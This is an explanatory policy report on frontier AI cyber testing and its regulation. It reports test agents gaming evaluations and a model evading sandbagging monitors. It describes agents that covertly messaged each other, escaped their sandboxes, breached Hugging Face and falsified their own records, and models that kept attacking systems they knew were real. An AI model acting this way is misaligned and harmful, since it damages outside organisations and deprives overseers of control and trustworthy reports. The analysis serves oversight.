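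Time was also limited. Apollo had three days with Astra, and it could test a version with a visible chain of thought at high speed for only two of them.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model seemed able to evade monitors built to detect it. OpenAI does not claim that Astra has done so without instructions, but a low score is harder to trust if a model can hide its abilities when told to.

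Scores can also be too high because models cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI had tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cyber evaluations, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Unless testers read the records of each run, they may mistake this cheating, which is a problem in itself, for the skill they wanted to measure.

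### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has increased since Apollo raised it as a concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

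Testers find it hard to build an environment without clues. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and taking steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This awareness can make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it expects a grade, or more dangerous than it is, if it attacks freely because it thinks nothing around it is real. AISI saw the second possibility as the main limitation of its supply-chain test, because Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it.

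However, a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not very reassuring, because the belief may be wrong. AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had described parts of their environment as simulated just before attacking real systems.

To check how much awareness of being tested affected its comparison between Astra and Sol, OpenAI removed the Codex tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% on the full set. This is a sensible check, but it only detects awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal misconduct there.

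### Tasks too short for the newest models

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier network, it had strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

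GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, with one more cut short by an infrastructure fault, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had access to that model from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra did.

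The result has some weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's setup let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended, and that no security staff were watching. The task was still far from trivial, since Sol failed every time. Because both Astra models always succeed, Zero Energy also cannot measure how much better the next model is.

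The same problem affects time horizons, a popular measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a fixed rate, often half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. Researchers estimate it by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rates. They need tasks long enough that the model often fails.

Suppose the longest task would take a human 20 hours, and that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model that completes the 20-hour task 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Its odds would be even on a task three times as long, so its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, is 60 hours. A model that completes the 20-hour task 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 and a horizon of 1,980 hours, about a year of full-time work. Twelve successes in twelve attempts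 are compatible with both horizons, so without longer tasks the researchers could only guess which was closer.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend AISI had measured by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* noted that nobody could tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A horizon also depends on the kind of task and the amount of computing allowed, so it is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do in a hospital's network.

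### Changes after the test

Each test covers one version of a model with one set of tools. Within about a month, AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name, and the second finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first.

Astra's tools changed too. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously, to Astra's system card. Such an agent has more opportunities to go wrong than a model that answers one request and stops. Even with the appendix, an outside tester who had spent three days with the earlier product would need to return to test the agents.

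When AISI announced the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair objection to treating the results as a description of the product, but AISI was measuring what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

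### What a rule that blocks releases could demand

These limits make it hard to show that a model is safe, but they matter much less to a tester who wants to show that it is dangerous. One complete run of The Last Ones proved that Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack, whatever its exact success rate. Weak elicitation makes such a result more impressive, because the model succeeded even though the testers may not have drawn out its full abilities.

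Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the laboratory result on Zero Energy did not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help. Both can be true because many real networks have weaker defences than Zero Energy.

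A rule that allowed a release only after tests had proved a model safe would therefore require proof that testers cannot provide. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 on a task as demanding as Zero Energy would take 300,000 runs without a failure. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50 million and cover only one scenario.

A rule that blocks a release when testers find a specified danger is much more practical. But it gives developers a reason to prefer weak tests, because testers with little time or computing power find less. The rule would have to set minimum conditions, such as testers' time and computing power and whether they get a version without safeguards. It would also have to require new tests when the developer adds something like an agent that runs continuously.

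A threshold based on only a few attempts can also miss models it is meant to block. If a regulator blocked any model that finished The Last Ones in more than half of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would escape the block 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts, this would fall to about 3%. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are clear, which would reduce the number of extra attempts needed. Alternatively, the regulator could begin the next stage of review after a single verified success.

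That next stage would have to take safeguards into account, because blocking every model that can attack a network when its filters are off would also keep those models from people who defend networks. The developer would have to show that its safeguards work, which brings back the problem of rare failures. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the model at least once 59% of the time. This figure does not describe the whole product, because OpenAI has further filters to catch what the model lets through and real attempts are not independent. But testing cannot reduce the remaining risk to zero, so whoever has the power to block a model has to decide how much risk to accept.

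Blocking a release would also protect people only temporarily. AISI estimates that models with published weights trail the leading closed ones by four to six months on cyber tasks, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's abilities during 2027. Withholding a closed model would mainly give organisations more time to repair their networks before anyone can download a similar model.

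## Tests in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations

To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers have to let it try, usually with its safeguards off. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents carried out the largest of these attacks.

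### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

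Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way of contacting the others. But the sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving notes for each other there. The first note asked for a missing file. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time, but the leaders who handled the later alarms did not know how much the agents were communicating.

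On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the wider network. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that these staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic had overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

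The next day, agents set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The operation was far larger than the small rogue deployments METR had considered plausible earlier in the year.

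The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden texts without using the intended flaws. But they had read about ExploitGym online and expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

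On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. They took complete control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. A few agents refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical", but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined.

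Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, told law enforcement, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models during the clean-up. Their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights.

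OpenAI had not noticed its agents' attack when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to agents that had moved on to the company's own research systems. The agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the public on 21 July.

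### How far the outside investigation reached

Two of the three outside investigators work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, as is METR's usual policy. Over six days at OpenAI's offices they read messages, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove anything confidential from their report. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training runs, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for repair. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. That account is fairly believable, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing missed warnings.

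The investigators also had far too much evidence to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although Sol was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them. About 7% of the agents had also falsified some of the commands shown in their own records while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones. Falsified records are a problem for anyone who assesses such models, because the records are usually the main evidence of what an agent did.

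METR has called for much deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that these investigations could take weeks or months.

### One contractor and several laboratories

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Irregular, the testing company that also examined GPT-6 Astra, had supplied the environments for all three tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

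In one test, Irregular gave a fictional target company a name that a real company's website also used. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

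Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Anthropic says it then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another organisation, Fortune (2026) reported. Irregular, which ran the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. In May, Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in another test run by Irregular. Google later confirmed this in a news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The news report also linked Irregular to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed.

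Laboratories have good reasons to share a contractor. It can develop expertise that each of them would struggle to build alone, and it sees how different models behave under similar conditions. But a mistake in its standard setup can affect every client, and clients may not tell each other about it. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement does not clearly cover faulty test environments.

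Government testers had trouble too. AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model did not escape its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. If some tests need internet access, cutting it off cannot be the whole remedy.

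### Why a check at release would have come too late

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and neither was Anthropic's research model, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered them. Anthropic's proposed law includes risk assessments for internal use, which would address this gap.

A release check might also have been misleading about models that did reach the public. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An examiner who saw only the finished product could have found it well behaved while OpenAI staff were running a much more dangerous version.

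More testing can also mean more accidents. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the 300,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 would lead to about 13 breaches. Better-sealed tests should cause far fewer, but a law that requires tests with the safeguards off also has to require testers to contain those tests.

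Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a set of rules that could serve as a starting point. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them. Under these rules, testers should block internet access by default and check the configuration before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out of the sandbox, ideally inside a second sandbox and under close supervision. Someone should monitor each run in real time and end it if the model strays.

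Two of the rules follow from the summer's failures. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks look for other ways to finish them. They should also give the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. If the claim that it has no access is false, as it was in Irregular's tests, the model has a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the simulation.

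These precautions are sensible, but a developer that sets the conditions for its own testers could also use them to restrict what the testers find. A public standard would reduce that risk, especially if it also applied to the developer's internal tests.

### How late the victims heard

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic contacted them three days after finding the cases, but the earliest of those cases dated from April, and the January attack remained undiscovered until August. A duty to tell victims promptly after discovery would have saved only a few days, so it would have to come with a duty to monitor tests closely enough to discover the attacks.

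A duty to report near misses might have done more in OpenAI's case. By 5 July the company knew that agents had taken over an internal service, though it did not yet know of any harm to an outsider. An authority told of this could have asked why the hacking tests were about to resume. Under a rule that covered only harm to others, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until the attack on Hugging Face was under way, and in practice would not have reported it until it learned of the attack on 20 July.

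Governments mostly learned what had happened from the companies' announcements. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement once it knew the source of the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Britain's data regulator said it was monitoring the incidents, IT Pro reported.

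In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Some American and European laws impose reporting duties on developers.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym within a day of the July alarm, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI says that work on Astra resumed gradually, and that safety research had priority in using the new, more secure environments.

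OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it first wanted to train smaller models, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the larger model would behave. This resembles a safety case, but for deciding whether to train a model rather than whether to release it. Deciding before training suits the dangers that appeared in July better, because a model can attack other systems while it is still in training.

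OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Before the attack, the monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests. They must now cover every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack, so they may work less well against a different one.

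The new requirement for staff to justify letting agents continue after a severe alert may matter more. In June the staff on call received a warning, understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Even so, it paused training of its most capable models again in September.

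Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. It restarted its internal tests with a filter that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task. It also paused outside testers' hacking tests of its unreleased models, which had resumed under the new rules by 31 August. It paused its riskier training for several weeks, which gave it time to build similar protections there. The halt to outside tests was understandable, but for a time fewer independent people could examine the models.

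Anthropic then agreed to a METR investigation on considerably better terms than OpenAI had given in July. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and gets records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

### Was it only poor engineering?

A sceptic could say that these cases show little more than careless engineering. Irregular's test environments had an open connection to the internet. OpenAI let thousands of supposedly isolated agents share a service, left its monitors off and ignored a warning. The sceptic would recommend better sandboxes and staff procedures, and would consider licensing AI models far too strong a response.

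In July, Anthropic initially described its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) similarly distinguished the configuration errors behind the Meta and Anthropic incidents from the OpenAI case, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw to get out of its test environment.

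Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation, conceding that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the original attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. None of its checks before release had revealed a problem this serious.

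Careless engineering may also have contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents for cheating during training, including one that broke into its testing software, copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to a greater degree than before that training. A developer therefore cannot rely on fixing the sandbox alone, because the model may behave the same way outside it.

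Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Requiring a licence to sell a model would not have prevented any of the attacks either, because they all happened in tests, and obtaining the licence might have involved more such tests. The case for licensing therefore has to rest mainly on what models can do when customers use them.

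But poor engineering is a reason for outside rules on testing, particularly when several of the richest laboratories make errors that harm organisations which never agreed to take part. If a government wanted to require a licence for anything because of these attacks, the obvious choice would be running hacking tests without safeguards. Applicants would have to show that they could contain the model, notice an escape and stop the test.

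## Voluntary federal testing in the United States

Nobody in the United States needs a federal licence to run hacking tests on an AI model without safeguards, or to release the model afterwards. In July 2023 leading AI companies voluntarily promised President Biden's administration that they would test their models before release, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed that October, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share their red-teaming results, but not to wait for approval. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order because it "hinders AI innovation", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked it on his first day back in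 office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. Later that year his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

### What the executive order covers

Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but put it off because he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower order on 2 June, the same day OpenAI published its own plan for federal testing.

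The testing provisions in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concern only what models can do in cyberattacks. Agencies measure this with a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. OpenAI had wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have the main responsibility.

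If the developer of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, decides to take part, it can ask the government during development whether Heron is a covered model. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to any other trusted partner. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure. Officials who handle Heron must follow rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

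The review therefore comes before even a limited release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the European Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and far more than the week or less that some outside testers have had. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that handed Heron over two days before its release would still comply with the order.

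The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies had finished on time, according to a White House official, and were discussing the next steps. The order's testing provisions do not cover biological weapons, the theft of model weights, or how well a developer contains its models. The 30-day review also does not cover models that a developer never plans to release, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

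If Heron does badly in testing, the order does not require its developer to change or delay anything. The government may share its assessment, and the developer decides what to do. Developers face no penalty for staying out of the framework. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Classified tests have an advantage because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warns that the secrecy may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Outsiders could not tell whether a model went unreviewed because it was weak or because the government had raised the threshold.

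### Pressure without a licence

Ropes & Gray called the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". Later in June, the Commerce Department showed how much power the government already had by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to suspend access to them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

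A developer that has seen this happen has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review, or with a request like the one in September that American agencies test new models before British agencies do. The administration has rejected licensing in principle while using other powers to stop particular models. A licensing law would at least have to specify what developers must show and who decides, whereas Anthropic had no published test to pass.

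Federal investigators can also test a product without the developer's consent once it is on sale. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. Its staff posed as customers and asked for help with building a bomb or causing economic damage. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each model produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, and that outside experts judged that the plans would work. The investigators encountered some safeguards in all four products, such as refused requests or suspended accounts, but got around them.

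The investigators ran only one test per model and did not reveal which model gave which answers, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies. But much of what they found, including instructions for explosives, lies outside the cyber tests in Trump's order. Even a flawless voluntary review could have missed it, and investigators who act as customers can find it only after release.

### A small testing centre with a new name

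CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

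CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, while the Associated Press reported an eightfold difference in funding. AISI employs roughly 100 people, so CAISI probably has about 30 or fewer.

The centre has had good access to models despite its small budget. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities with experts from other agencies. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of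 the agreements from its website without explanation.

CAISSI's work also extends beyond the cyber tests in the order. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but the answers could also help someone make a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. The partners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They had announced the partnership in February 2025, and their first test appeared 20 months later. In that time, the leading developers each released several generations of models.

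CAISI's findings rarely reach the public. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, and Congress began asking why in August. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because the companies may have left out problems it reported. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

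The federal AI testing agency has also lost two directors this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

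Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped that working closer to Trump would bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. Officials who ignored CAISI's tests of the Anthropic models in June might listen to testers who work near them, but the public would have less reason to believe a favourable result that the White House chose to announce.

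More money would help with staffing. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told a House committee in July that experts in testing AI can easily earn more at private companies and that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The month before, the House science committee had unanimously approved a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the work needed closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

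### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises the four commitments in the one-page Accord. Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry during training and use, and that stop the models from entering systems they should not. It also promised an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to review compliance.

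These promises cover some of what the June order leaves out. Monitoring during training could catch agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and the controls apply to biology and chemistry as well as hacking. But the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

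Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to agree on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before its client has set the standards for the audit. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards, so a company with lax standards could pass an audit that one with stricter standards would fail. The Accord also gives auditors no power to delay a release.

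A few days after the signing, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy and report on the risks of AI within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The force must also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do.

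### The administration's case against binding tests

On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Much of the case for this preference rests on competition with China. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race and that whoever builds the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. If that is right, a compulsory test that delays only American models could help China catch up, and the United States might then have less influence over how safely anyone builds AI.

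The strength of this argument depends on how long the test takes and what developers do in the meantime. Suppose every new American model had to wait 30 days for a review while its developer kept working on the next one. Each model would arrive a month later, but the time between models would stay the same, so the United States would lose one month of its lead in total rather than one month with every release. AISI estimates that closed models lead open ones by four to six months on cyber tasks. If the American lead over China is similar, the review would reduce it by a sixth to a quarter, which is a real loss but would leave most of the lead intact.

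Developers would lose revenue and customer feedback while waiting for a review, and they would lose more if a centre with about 30 staff fell behind and reviews took months. These are reasons to fund the testers properly before making their tests compulsory.

Speed also matters for defence. The June order says that the government wants the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly" against threats, and a hospital waiting for a better tool to find flaws in its network remains exposed to attack. A binding rule could reduce much of this risk by letting selected defenders use a model during the review. The June order already envisages giving trusted partners early access after the government has had it.

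Some officials also distrust rules that the leading companies help to write. Before becoming a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that these companies might be trying to keep challengers out. His worry is reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for lawyers and safety teams that a new company cannot afford. Limiting the tests to models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small companies, but not one that builds a very capable model cheaply. Public funding for the tests would help such a company.

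The leading companies can still influence policy under voluntary arrangements. Technology leaders reportedly called Trump before he postponed the broader order in May, and the companies write the standards for their own controls under the Accord. A bill in Congress would at least go through public debate and a recorded vote.

### Foreign models with published weights

An American law can require testing of OpenAI's models before release, but not of models whose weights a company in Beijing publishes for anyone to download. Suppose the government blocks Heron, an American model, because it is too good at hacking, and six months later a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. Criminals can then use the foreign model, while companies that wanted Heron to defend their networks have gone without it. Opponents of binding tests can argue that the rule would have delayed the danger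 by six months and cost American developers their sales during that time.

Organisations could use the delay to repair their systems, but they need help. The June order directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. A compulsory review could give the clearinghouse early warning of what the next generation of models will be able to find.

Export controls on advanced chips could lengthen the delay, because foreign developers would have less computing power to train comparable models. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development relies partly on this. But chip controls cannot recall weights that are already public, and they matter less as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. Controls on the export of models, which the government used against Mythos and Fable, do not stop foreign developers from publishing their own. They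 may even help those developers, because customers that American companies can no longer serve may switch to foreign models.

The United States could instead apply its rule to anyone who sells or hosts a model in the country, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company that wanted American subscribers would have to submit its model for testing, and so would an American cloud company that offered the Chinese model to its customers. American developers and their foreign competitors would then face the same rule in the American market. The government could also bar federal agencies and power companies from using untested models. These measures would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy on a private computer, but they would keep untested models out of many important systems.

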